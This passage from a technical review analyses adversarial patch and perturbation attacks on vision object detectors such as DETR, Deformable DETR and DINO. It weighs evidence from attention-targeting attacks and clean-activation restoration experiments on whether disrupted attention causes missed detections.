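These patches don't completely isolate the effect of attention, because pixels that change a token's key also change its value. A captured head takes weight away from the tokens on objects and copies the patch's value into tokens across the image, and either effect could cause detections to fail. The backbone also spreads the patch's influence to neighbouring tokens. But the damage depends on the one token the attack targets, since restoring that token's clean value brought back nearly all the lost accuracy.

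The usual test greatly overstated how robust these detectors were. R101 kept 58% of its accuracy with an ordinary patch, which could reasonably have suggested that a patch in the corner does moderate harm. It kept only 4% when the patch was designed to target attention. Many kinds of stronger attack could have lowered the score, but the gradient analysis also gives a reason why the ordinary attack fell short.

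Part of the overstatement came from optimizing the patches without momentum. On ViT-B, an ordinary patch covering 0.5% of the image left 13.5% of images correctly classified, and adding an attention term lowered this to 2.6%. Momentum, a standard improvement that averages the gradient over several steps, lowered it to 3.1% without the attention term, and the two together lowered it to 0.1%. On DeiT-B with momentum, accuracy fell from 16.8% to 13.1% with one version of the attention term but rose to 19.3% with another. So an attack may be weak because it is poorly optimized rather than because it overlooks a mechanism, and targeting attention helps more on some networks than on others.

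The same classifiers are also a good test of the explanation for how the patch's influence spreads. In a convolutional network, a patch should matter less when it is far from the object, but with dot-product attention, distance should make little difference. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre, where the main object usually is, the accuracy of the convolutional ResNet-50 fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. ViT-B's accuracy stayed close to zero, and DeiT-B's changed only from 13.1% to 11.7%.

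A conspicuous patch doesn't capture attention automatically. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou, Zhang and Wijaya, 2023) tested DETR on 128 COCO photographs with adversarial stickers of random size and position. If the sticker overlapped no object, DETR still detected the objects as accurately as before, although in one example it also labelled the sticker a person with 96% confidence. When the sticker did overlap an object, accuracy fell for other objects too. Zou and colleagues judged the attention maps by eye, and their attack objective had no term for attention. The results still fit the account above, in which any token can attend to the patch but does so strongly only if the patch's key matches the token's query.

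An attention map from a single layer can also fail to show that a patch has captured attention. Lovisotto and colleagues found successful attacks on classifiers in which the last layer's map had barely changed, because the patch had captured attention in an earlier layer.

### Deformable attention has no shared key

Dot-product attention takes a lot of computation, because the number of query–key pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling DETR's resolution in both directions quadruples the number of tokens and, as Carion and colleagues note, multiplies the computation in the encoder's attention by 16. Attention is also slow to train, because the weights start out nearly uniform and take hundreds of passes through the training images to concentrate on a few useful places.

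Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, addressed both problems by letting each token sample only a few points. For one head, the output for token i is

Σ_k a_ik v(p_i + Δ_ik),

where p_i is the token's own position, Δ_ik is the offset to its k-th sampling point, and v(·) is the value at that point, interpolated from the nearest grid positions. The sum runs over a handful of points, often four on each of several feature maps at different scales. The layer computes both the offsets and the weights a_ik from the features of token i alone.

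The attack on DETR works by changing the dot product between a query and a key, and this formula has no such dot product. A token at position (20, 20) might sample the points (18, 20), (21, 23), (20, 17) and (25, 20). A patch at (2, 2) can change the features there completely, and in that layer the token will still sample the same four points with the same weights. In dot-product attention, a patch raises its own weight by changing its own key, but here the attacker has to change the features of the thousands of tokens that do the sampling.

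Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues confirmed in *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025) that attacks on dot-product attention don't transfer to deformable attention, and they designed new attacks for it. Their preprint, *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), gives two reasons for the failure. Many tokens never use even the most popular sampling point, and each token's choice of points changes with its features, so there is no stable pattern to exploit.

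Their solution uses two kinds of patch. Source patches change the features of the tokens around them so that those tokens sample the location of a target patch and give it more weight. The target patch contains the pattern that disrupts detection. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025) compares this with simpler attacks on Deformable DETR, whose clean score was about 50:

| Attack | Patches evenly spread | Patches placed at random |
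|---|---|---|
| Designed for dot-product attention | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| Moves sampling points towards chosen places | 5.5 | 22.1 |
| Moves sampling points away from chosen places | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| One kind of patch that attracts sampling points and disrupts detection | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Separate source and target patches | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Alam and colleagues optimized the attacks in the second and third rows without using the detector's output. The attack that drove sampling points away from the chosen places did more damage than the one that gathered them there. Detection can therefore fail without all the tokens sampling a malicious patch. Making them sample the wrong places may be enough, although the patches could also have damaged the features in other ways.

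Patch position matters more for deformable attention than for dot-product attention. All the attacks worked better when the patches were evenly spread, and adding target patches also helped. Alam and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra target patches to the shorter average distance from each position to the nearest target. In DETR, one patch in a corner could capture attention across a whole image, but in Deformable DETR a patch has to be close enough to the tokens whose attention it redirects.

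The evidence that the two kinds of patch work together is weaker. A single kind of patch that did both jobs was almost as effective, and both attacks brought the score so close to zero that they are hard to compare. The comparison also lacks an ordinary patch, optimized only to disrupt detection, which would show how much redirecting the sampling points added. Heat maps show more sampling points landing on the target as optimization proceeds. In one series, the detector's score fell from 47 to 20 to 0 over the same period, but the patches were optimized for both goals at once, so the shift in sampling points may not have caused the drop in score.

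Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, a detector that combines views from seven cameras and lets tokens from one view sample features from the others. The attack still worked when the source patches and target patches were in different views. A source patch can't affect another camera's view through the backbone, so if it strengthens a target patch there, it must do so through attention. Showing that it does would again require a test with the target patches alone, because each patch may simply damage its own view.

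### Object tokens and the decoder

In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a patch should try to capture every query, even in DETR. In the attention maps they examined, tokens attended more to nearby positions and to other tokens on the same object, and a trained patch mostly changed attention nearby. They argued that object and background tokens have such different features that a single patch can't easily attract both.

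This seems to conflict with the tight cluster of queries that Lovisotto and colleagues described, but the two attacks have different aims. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each image with full access to the detector, and in DETR they needed only one head in which the queries share a direction. Wang and colleagues wanted one patch that works on many images and on detectors it wasn't optimized for, which is much harder.

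The patch sits on a person and targets only the tokens inside that person's box, drawing their attention to itself. In a test of this targeting, the patch's gain in attention from tokens on objects was 4.8 times its gain from background tokens. The ratio was 1.3 for Patch-Fool, which targets all tokens.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the decoder, which earlier attacks on attention had ignored. Each decoder layer adds information from the encoder's tokens to an object query's existing vector, so the result depends on both the corrupted tokens and what the query already contains. In DETR, the result became more similar to the existing vector with each layer, which suggests that the patch's influence declines in later decoder layers. They tried to counter this by making the existing vector contribute less. They couldn't simply raise the patch's weight, because each object query tends to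 detect objects in a particular part of the image, and it is hard to know in advance which queries will draw on the patch. The decoder term improved the attack moderately, while the encoder term improved it by over 20 points.

They then computed patches on DETR and tested them on five other detection transformers. The figures below show how much average precision each detector lost in detecting people on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. Without a patch, the detectors scored between 75 and 85.

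| Detector | Backbone | Ordinary patch | Patch-Fool | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | ResNet-50 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 64.4 |
| DAB-DETR | ResNet-50 | 26.4 | 33.9 | 60.4 |
| Conditional-DETR | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| DINO | Swin | 16.7 | 12.5 | 38.5 |

The localized patch did the most damage on every detector, including the two with deformable attention, Deformable DETR and DINO. Patch-Fool did less damage than an ordinary patch on DINO but slightly more on Deformable DETR. Only the DINO result is what one would expect if capturing all queries has no counterpart in deformable attention.

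The type of attention therefore can't fully explain the transfer. Deformable DETR doesn't compute the logits that these patches were optimized to raise, yet it lost 56.6 points, not far from the 60 to 69 lost by the other three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. DINO, with a different backbone, lost only 38.5. The patch may do much of its damage by disrupting features in similar backbones before any attention takes place. Wang and colleagues could separate this effect from the patch's effect on attention by testing the same patch on versions of Deformable DETR and DINO that share a backbone, and by measuring in each whether the sampling points move towards the patch.

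## Replacing attacked activations with clean ones

If a patch hides objects from DETR by drawing attention to one token, restoring that token should bring the objects back. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on the 100 photographs and four detectors they had attacked. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far about which activations make an attack on an object detector work.

### Restoring one token in DETR

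They passed the clean image and the patched image through the backbone, replaced one position of the attacked feature map with its clean value, and ran the encoder and decoder on the result. That position lies under the middle of the patch, and the attention attacks target its token. The patch's other changes to the feature map remained. These are extensive, because a 64-pixel patch overlaps the image squares of nine tokens in R50 and R101, and of 16 in the DC5 versions, which have a finer grid. The backbone's receptive fields spread the patch's influence further.

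The table gives mAP before and after the swap, and the share of the lost mAP that the swap restored. The ordinary patches are designed only to make the detector miss objects, and the attention patches only to attract queries in the first encoder layer.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Ordinary patch, before → after | Restored share | Attention patch, before → after | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
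| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 → 38.96 | 22% | 29.52 → 52.13 | 96% |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 → 17.51 | 0% | 15.03 → 53.48 | 98% |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 → 33.35 | 7% | 2.05 → 50.71 | 93% |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 → 35.67 | 4% | 10.18 → 57.11 | 101% |

On DC5-R50, the two patches did nearly the same damage, with scores of 17.67 and 15.03. But restoring one of about 2,500 tokens recovered 38.45 of the 39.22 points lost to the attention patch (98%) and none of the points lost to the ordinary patch.

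Smaller patches gave the same pattern. Across all four detectors and three patch sizes, the swap restored between 0% and 23% of the score lost to ordinary patches. For patches that targeted attention, whether or not they also aimed to make the detector miss objects, it restored between 89% and 102%. Lovisotto and colleagues say in one place that the swap removes the entire effect and in another that it removes a large part of it. The second description fits R101 better, since one patch left that detector 5.6 points below its clean score even after the swap.

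Restoring the targeted token on DC5-R50 raised mAP from 7.34 to 52.92 for the patch with both aims, whereas it left mAP at about 17.5 for the ordinary patch. If the patch with both aims had kept all the damage of an ordinary patch and also captured attention, its restored score should have been about 17.5 too. Optimizing for both aims therefore seems to have removed nearly all the damage that an ordinary patch does through other tokens, leaving a patch that works through the targeted one.

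### How far the token result goes

Lovisotto and colleagues designed the attention patches to use this token, so it is not very surprising that the damage depends on it. The design didn't guarantee the result, because the patch also changed neighbouring tokens, and those changes could have hidden objects by themselves. But the comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary patch wasn't designed around the token that the researchers restored, and restoring a different one might have helped more. A fairer test would restore each token near the patch in turn, then blocks of three by three and five by five, and compare how quickly detection recovers under the two attacks.

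A restored share near zero also doesn't show that the token was harmless, since the ordinary patch may have corrupted several tokens that could each hide the objects. Results from models that process images and text are another reason for caution. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that replacing only the last token left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged, while replacing the full sequence gave very different results. For DETR, the missing experiment is to put the single attacked token into the clean run. If the objects disappear, that token is enough to hide them.

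If the ordinary patch's damage is spread over the tokens it covers, a smaller patch should concentrate more of it in the central token. When the patch shrank from 64 to 48 pixels, the restored share rose from 7% to 15% on R101 but fell from 22% to 14% on R50. These results are inconclusive, though spreading may still be the right explanation.

The experiment also can't separate changes in where attention goes from changes in the content it retrieves. Lovisotto and colleagues call the replaced item a key, but they identify it as a unit of the backbone's feature map, which is the whole token from which the encoder computes a query, a key and a value. Restoring it therefore corrects both the attention the token receives and the content it passes on.

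Suppose a token on a dog normally collects evidence worth 1 from the rest of the image. Under attack, it gives the patch an attention weight of 0.9, and the patch's value is −2, so it collects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7. Restoring only the patch's key returns the weight to almost zero and the evidence to about 1. Restoring only the patch's value, to 0, leaves the weight at 0.9 but still raises the evidence to 0.1, a restored share of 1.8/2.7, or 67%. Restoring the whole token gives a share of about 1, which doesn't distinguish the key's effect from the value's.

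Repeating the swap at later layers would show when the damage spreads. The attention patches target the first encoder layer. Restoring the token after that layer should be too late, because attention has already mixed its value into the other tokens. If a late swap still restored most of the accuracy, much of the damage would have to occur in the later layers.

With 100 photographs and no error bars, differences of a point or two mean little. Two of the detectors scored slightly above their clean mAP after some of the swaps. The contrast between 98% and 0% is far too large to be due to chance, but the 22% on R50 is hard to interpret without results for individual photographs.

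### Corrupting three channels in a classifier

Work on image classifiers has replaced activations at the level of single channels. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, put attacked channels into the clean run rather than clean channels into the attacked run. They did this in the first convolutional layer of three small or medium-sized networks, using only images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy always started at 100%.

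One of the networks was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its first layer has 16 channels, which makes 560 possible sets of three. With a perturbation bounded at 8/255, attacked values in the worst set of three cut accuracy by 98 percentage points, even though the other 13 channels kept their clean values. Most sets of three had little effect. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, attacked values in four of 32 channels were enough to cut accuracy by more than half.

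The three channels reduced accuracy more together than their separate effects would suggest. No single channel cut it by more than 19 points, so if the effects added up, all three would have cut it by at most 57. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Later layers may respond to the combination, or each channel may push the score towards the wrong class by a similar amount, so that most images cross the decision boundary only when all three are combined.

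Two other attacks on the same network needed almost all 16 channels to do comparable damage. Coppola and Lee take this as a sign that attacks affect the network's internals in very different ways, but there is a simpler explanation. Both of these attacks look for a small change that is just enough to flip the label, whereas the first attack can change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. If all 16 attacked channels together are barely enough to flip the label, no small subset will be. The raw scores support this explanation, since the sets of channels with the largest effect under one attack were mostly the same under the other two.

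Coppola and Lee also found that the most vulnerable channels tend to have filters with larger weights. This makes sense because larger weights amplify the perturbation more, though they also amplify the ordinary image. Their plots repeat the same few channels, once for each set size, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the number of points suggests.

They did not try restoring the three worst channels in the attacked run. Doing so might not repair the classification, since the remaining 13 attacked channels could still be enough to cause the error.

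### Restoring single channels in a classifier

In a student report at Stanford, Rathi and Yu attacked GoogLeNet, an older convolutional classifier, on 256 ImageNet photographs, with a random wrong label as the target for each. They then replaced each convolutional channel's activations, one channel at a time, with those from the clean photograph and measured what share of the logit difference between the right and wrong labels this restored.

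In the worked example, a typical channel restored about 0.2% of the difference, but one channel near the end of the network restored 21%. The best channel for each photograph restored about 20% on average. Small sets of connected channels found by search, usually two or three channels each, restored 26% on average. One such set changed the prediction from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.8% confidence.

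Rathi and Yu conclude that the adversarial effect is located in a single channel or a small circuit. This conclusion is too strong, because on average about three quarters of the effect remained after the replacement. They also tested whether the best share was above zero, but this test is very weak because the largest of several thousand noisy measurements will nearly always be above zero.

Their negative result is more convincing. The 256 photographs had 184 different best channels. When they attacked one photograph with 256 different target labels, they found 54, and when they attacked 256 photographs with the same target label, they found 87. The best channel therefore depends on both the photograph and the target. A defence that repaired one fixed channel would be unlikely to stop attacks like these.

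In 254 of the 256 cases, the best channel was in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu infer that the attack exploits the later layers. Their result and Coppola and Lee's success with the first layer could both hold in the same network, despite the apparent contradiction, because corrupting a few early channels can disrupt everything computed from them, and restoring only one leaves the others corrupted. The damage could therefore start early, even if replacing a single channel can repair it only in a later layer, where the clean value reflects enough of the earlier computation.

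Rathi and Yu also tried to repair the image itself by adjusting the attacked pixels until the most important channel came close to its clean value. GoogLeNet's accuracy rose from 0% to 22%, compared with 74% on the clean images. This suggests that the channel matters, but any further change to the pixels might disturb a finely tuned perturbation. They would need to repeat the procedure with a randomly chosen channel to show that this one mattered.

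### The choice of layer

Izadi and colleagues studied which layers to copy activations from in vision transformers that classify images. Their study involved no attacks. They copied the activations for one small region of a photograph into a run on a blank image and measured how strongly the classifier favoured the photograph's label. They repeated this, extending the copying to later and later layers. The resulting maps were most faithful when the copying stopped at an intermediate layer.

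Their attention measurements suggest why. Over the early layers, tokens on an object attend increasingly to other tokens on the same object. This preference peaks around the middle of the network, before the background mixes in. With the CLIP classifier, the brightest point of the map fell on the object in 74% of images, compared with 56% for Grad-CAM. With the DINOv2 classifier, it did so in only 41%, slightly less than with the best other method. The middle layers are therefore a good place to start when investigating which part of a dog an attack disrupted, but the best depth in DETR may be quite different because its encoder starts from backbone features that already cover large regions.

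The right layer also depends on what the replacement is meant to change. In Huang and Chang's counting model, replacing the token of an object present in both images worked in the middle layers, but inserting the token of an extra object changed the answer only in early layers. So a share of zero at one layer doesn't rule out a large effect at another.

### The closest work on current detectors

No published study seems to have gone through a current detector layer by layer, replacing attacked activations with clean ones. Such sweeps are clearly feasible, since *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one on four families of models that answer questions about images. The researchers corrupted the visual tokens with random noise and restored one component at a time.

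Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, came closest to this on detectors, but they damaged the network instead of the image. They set random portions of the attention weights to zero in DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO, and measured labels and box positions separately. Zeroing half of the weights in DETR's encoder attention lowered the box score by 39 points and the label score by 29. Doing the same to the decoder's attention over the image lowered the box score by 26 points, and the label score fell only at this level of damage, the highest tested. Encoder damage lowered Deformable DETR's scores only about half as much as DETR's.

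When Hütten and colleagues damaged one encoder layer at a time, box positions became increasingly inaccurate from the fourth layer on. The attention patches, however, work by targeting the first layer. These findings are compatible because a detector may still work well when an early layer loses 30% of its weights at random, yet fail when a patch makes that layer send the wrong information everywhere. An attack may therefore work through parts that removal experiments show the network can do without.

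Another hypothesis comes from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), which concludes that the backbone matters more to robustness than the detection-specific modules do. The evidence includes redesigned detectors with deeper backbones and smaller heads, which scored better on both clean and attacked images. But comparing separately trained detectors can't show how an attack works inside any one of them.

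### A stage-by-stage test of Faster R-CNN

The three photographs that Vellaichamy and colleagues compared by eye are a good starting point for a replacement study, because the error seems to start at a different stage in each. In the usual design, the pyramid maps P2 to P5 feed both the proposal network and the region head, and P6 feeds only the proposal network. A researcher can supply each of these nine connections with either clean or attacked features.

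The researcher can also mix outputs within a stage. Anchors are the same in both runs, so the proposal network can take its objectness scores from the clean run and its box offsets from the attacked one. If both runs use the same proposals, the region head can likewise take its class scores from one run and its final box corrections from the other. Each of the three explanations then makes a prediction that could fail:

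| Error | Explanation suggested by the maps | Swap that should undo the error | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented objects around a kite | The attack raises objectness in the sky | Clean objectness scores at P2 | The objects remain until the region head gets clean features |
| Displaced box on a train | The attack distorts the coarse box offsets | Clean offsets at P6 | The box stays displaced until the region head gets clean features |
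| Bear labelled as a dog | The attack weakens the fine features | Clean P2 | The label recovers only with clean P4 or P5 |

All three explanations could easily fail. The proposal network passes on up to 1,000 boxes, so some probably lie in the sky even in the clean run, and attacked features could make the region head label those as cars. The region head also makes the final correction to every box, so it could move the train's box whatever the proposal network did. And if the region head takes the bear's features from P4 or P5, restoring P2 will leave the label wrong.

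Nine connections give only 512 combinations of clean and attacked features, so the researcher could test all of them. This would reveal errors that disappear only when two connections both carry clean features, as well as errors that disappear when either of two connections does. Testing 500 photographs would take 256,000 runs, fewer than Rathi and Yu needed for their sweep over GoogLeNet's channels.

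Mixing clean and attacked pyramid maps may still produce combinations that no photograph would, which is the problem Grant and colleagues describe. Swapping the proposals is safer because they are only boxes, and the region head already has to handle both good and bad ones. If clean proposals and attacked features together give the correct detection, an unnatural mixture is unlikely to explain the result.

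The researcher should measure each error directly: the confidence of detections in the sky, the train's IoU with its true box, and the raw "bear" score minus the raw "dog" score. The researcher should also check the other boxes in the photograph, because an intervention can improve one prediction and make the whole set worse, as Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*. They used DETR and DINO on unattacked images and chose the two queries that best matched an object. In one decoder layer, they stopped the second-best query from attending to the best one, and compared the result with the same cut made at an unrelated query.

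The second-best query's prediction improved by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO, measured as class score times IoU. Average quality across all objects in the image fell by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO when each object kept its original query. Both changes occurred in 302 of 710 images for DETR and 460 of 710 for DINO. When Zhang and Zhang rematched queries to objects, DETR's average drop shrank and was no longer clearly different from zero, but DINO's remained. A replacement that restores the bear's detection could similarly worsen detection of other objects in the photograph, and whether a researcher observes this may depend on how they match boxes to objects.

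## Whether disrupted attention causes missed detections

An adversarial patch can hide objects from DETR by drawing attention to a single token, and restoring that token brings most of the detections back. A bounded perturbation slightly changes every token, so there is no single token to restore. DETR's attention maps deteriorate under these perturbations too, and several researchers have suggested that this causes the missed detections. But the deterioration could instead be a side effect of whatever does cause them.

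### Attention maps that lose the object

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri and colleagues compared attention maps from DETR's last encoder layer for a sample COCO photograph. On the clean image, the bright region covered the whole object. Two standard attacks, PGD and C&W, shrank this region. PGD follows the gradient of the detector's error in repeated steps, while C&W looks for a very small perturbation that still causes a wrong label. A third attack, which they designed for DETR by including the losses from every decoder layer, left the fewest bright areas. They take this as a sign that the third attack affected the predictions most.

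The scores only partly support the claim that disrupted attention causes missed detections. On DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, the new attack lowered mAP from 42.0 to 8.4. PGD lowered it to 9.5 with small steps and to 7.0 with larger ones, so the new attack was not always the most damaging. PGD with small steps also lowered average recall from 57.4 to 20.9. The detector therefore missed many objects, although recall also counts a mislabelled object as missed.

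Yahn and colleagues followed DETR's attention while an attack was in progress. Their attack, AFOG, multiplies a perturbation P by a map A that holds a weight for each pixel:

x_adv = clip(x + A ⊙ P),

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and "clip" keeps every pixel within about 8/255 of its original value. A starts at 1 everywhere, and P starts as random noise. In each of ten steps, the attack compares the detector's boxes and labels with its clean predictions and adjusts both A and P to increase the difference. A gradually concentrates the perturbation where it does the most harm, which improved the results by 15.1% on average. Yahn and colleagues call A an attention map, but it is part of the attack and has nothing to do with the detector's own attention.

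Yahn and colleagues tested the AFOG attack on twelve detection transformers. It lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 4.1, and only DETA kept an mAP above 20 (25.6, down from 62.9). AFOG-V, a variant designed to make the detector report nothing, left all twelve with an mAP between 0.9 and 5.1.

One attention map shows how strongly DETR's last encoder layer linked a marked point on an elephant to the rest of the photograph. The elephant's shape is visible in the map during the early steps of the attack but is gone by the eighth. In a comparison of one successful attack with two failed ones, the attention maps lost the object's shape only in the successful case.

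Yahn and colleagues call this loss "catastrophic forgetting". The term normally describes a network that loses an old skill because training on new data overwrote its weights. AFOG freezes the weights and changes only the image, so DETR would still detect the elephant in the original photograph as well as before.

The two failed attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem. In one, AFOG's pixel weights had concentrated on a distant person, and in the other they had mostly missed a fire hydrant. If the perturbation was badly aimed, the main object's backbone features, attention and detection may all have survived, and we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. Photographs where the detection failed but the attention map stayed intact, or the reverse, would be more useful.

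AFOG also works on detectors without attention. It lowered YOLOv3's score from 83.4 to about 2, that of SSD (another single-stage convolutional detector) from 76.1 to 0.5, and Faster R-CNN's from 67.4 to about 2. Disrupted attention might still explain why DETR fails, but this kind of attack can succeed without it.

Work on image classifiers gives more reason for caution. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) compares one classifier's attention maps before and after three very faint attacks, one each on the image's pixels, the magnitude of its frequency components and their phase. The average correlation between clean and attacked maps was 0.92 for the pixel attack, 0.89 for phase and 0.87 for magnitude. The magnitude attack changed attention the most but was usually weaker than the phase attack. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation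 Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that clean and attacked activations in a classifier diverge in the middle layers, particularly in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, so attention may get the focus simply because it is the easiest part of a transformer to plot.

### An attack that targets only attention

Jayasundara and colleagues intervene on attention instead of only observing it. Their attack's objective has no term for boxes or labels. They run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens inside every box with a confidence above 0.5. For each of these tokens, they create a corrupted version of the attention logits in the last encoder layer. They then adjust the image in ten steps, within a bound of 8/255, to bring the real logits as close as possible to the corrupted ones.

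The experiments tested four corruptions of the attention logits. Dispersion sets all the logits to zero, so the token attends equally to the whole image. Re-ranking subtracts each logit from the largest one, which makes the most attended token the least attended. Permutation shuffles the logits at random, so the weights keep their sizes but go to unrelated tokens. Peak suppression gives the highest logit to the least attended token and lowers all the others to the minimum.

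The table shows how each would affect a token whose logits towards four tokens are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and lists the measured mAP on DETR and on DINO with a Swin-L backbone.

| Corruption | Target logits | Attention weights (%) | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 83, 11, 4, 2 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| None (random noise) | – | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
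| Re-ranking | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 9, 24, 66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Permutation (one example) | 1, 4, 0, 2 | 4, 83, 2, 11 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Peak suppression | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 95 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbation. Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness must lie in attention itself, since four very different corruptions all work. Another possibility is that reaching any of the four targets requires a large change to the tokens' features, and that this change does the damage.

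The choice of layer made a moderate difference. Targeting dispersion at one layer of DETR's encoder at a time left mAP at 3.60, 4.61, 7.36, 3.36, 2.57 and 0.97 for layers 1 to 6. Targeting all six together left it at 1.03, which was no more effective than targeting the last layer alone. Jayasundara and colleagues point out that the last layer feeds the decoder directly. Another possible reason it was the most effective target is that a perturbation can reach its logits only through the backbone and the five earlier layers, and may corrupt more on the way. Neither explains why the third layer was the hardest to exploit.

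The attack was much weaker when it targeted the attention weights after the softmax, where gradients are smaller. In that case, re-ranking left mAP at 7.45 instead of 1.28.

The two objectives also have different targets, however. Adding 10 to every logit in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Dispersion on the weights is therefore complete once all the logits in a row are equal, whereas dispersion on the logits requires them all to be zero. The logit attack may change the features more than disrupting attention requires, and some of its extra damage could come from that. Measuring how far the weights moved in each version would help settle this. If both versions flattened attention equally but one left a much higher mAP, attention couldn't explain the difference.

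On DINO, dispersion lowered mAP from 56.8 to 4.73. The corruptions apply to the weights that each token gives its few sampling points, and the attack has no target for where the points lie. Dispersion should therefore make the weights equal while the token still draws on the same places. It would be surprising if equal weights alone did that much harm, so the perturbation probably also moved the sampling points or damaged the features there.

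Jayasundara and colleagues compared dispersion with AFOG on eight detectors, using the same bound and number of steps. The table also includes the scores that Yahn and colleagues reported for AFOG-V.

| Detector and backbone | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
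| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion did more damage than the basic AFOG on every detector except the one with a ConvNeXt backbone, where the two practically tied. But AFOG-V, which targets only the detector's output, did more damage than dispersion on all six versions of DINO. Re-ranking might have narrowed the gap, since it brought Swin-L down to 1.44, compared with 2.4 for AFOG-V. Targeting attention has a clear advantage only on the two DETR models, which use dot-product attention.

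Even there, a better attack on the output might work just as well. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* reports that an ordinary PGD attack on the class scores lowered the accuracy of DN-DETR, a successor of DETR, from 41.4 to 0.1. This attack used twice as many steps but only half the perturbation bound.

### From a sufficient target to a cause

The argument that ordinary attacks hide objects by disrupting attention has four premises:

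1. A perturbation that targets only the encoder's attention removes nearly all detections.
2. It removes them by corrupting attention, and not through the other changes it makes.
3. Ordinary attacks, which target boxes and labels, also corrupt attention.
4. In those attacks, the corrupted attention is what makes the detections fail.

The experiments on DETR establish the first premise about as firmly as one could ask.

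Jayasundara and colleagues' results don't establish that disrupted attention causes missed detections. Their attack's objective targets attention logits, but the attacker can change only pixels, and as with patches, a change that alters the queries and keys will nearly always alter the values too. Their diagram of the method shows the value vectors unchanged. That is true of the target they write down, in which only the logits are corrupted, but not of the attacked image. Each encoder layer also adds its output to the token's existing vector, so damaged features can reach the decoder without passing through attention.

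A perturbation computed on DETR's logits lowered the score of DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2 to 12.19, although DINO's encoder has no query–key logits. Much of the damage may occur in the backbone, which is the same type in both detectors. An easy check would be to run the same attacked images through Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Faster R-CNN has no attention, so any accuracy it lost would have to come from something else.

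Attacks on other internal targets can also break detectors without using a detection loss. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) presents an attack that reduces the spread of values, or dispersion, in an internal feature map of a separate convolutional network. This is unrelated to dispersing attention. The resulting images lowered the mAP of several detectors to 12.8 on average. Jayasundara and colleagues compared their attack with random noise and with attacks on the output, but the most useful control would be an attack on DETR's value vectors or backbone features with the same bound and number of steps. If that also lowered mAP to about 1, attention would be only one of several sufficient targets.

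In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind on models that answer questions about images, not on detectors. They computed perturbations to push one component of the image encoder as far as possible from its clean state. Each perturbation had to work on many images. The table shows how often the attacks on the middle layers succeeded in a classification task.

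| Target in the middle layers | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| Queries | 35.8% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Keys | 48.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Values | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |

Attacking the values worked best in all three models, which counts against the idea that attention weights are a transformer's special weakness. But the softmax may have weakened the attack on the weights, as it did in DETR, and on two of the models attacking the queries and keys worked almost as well as attacking the values. As in the DETR experiment, a perturbation that targets values also changes attention, so its success doesn't show that the values alone were responsible.

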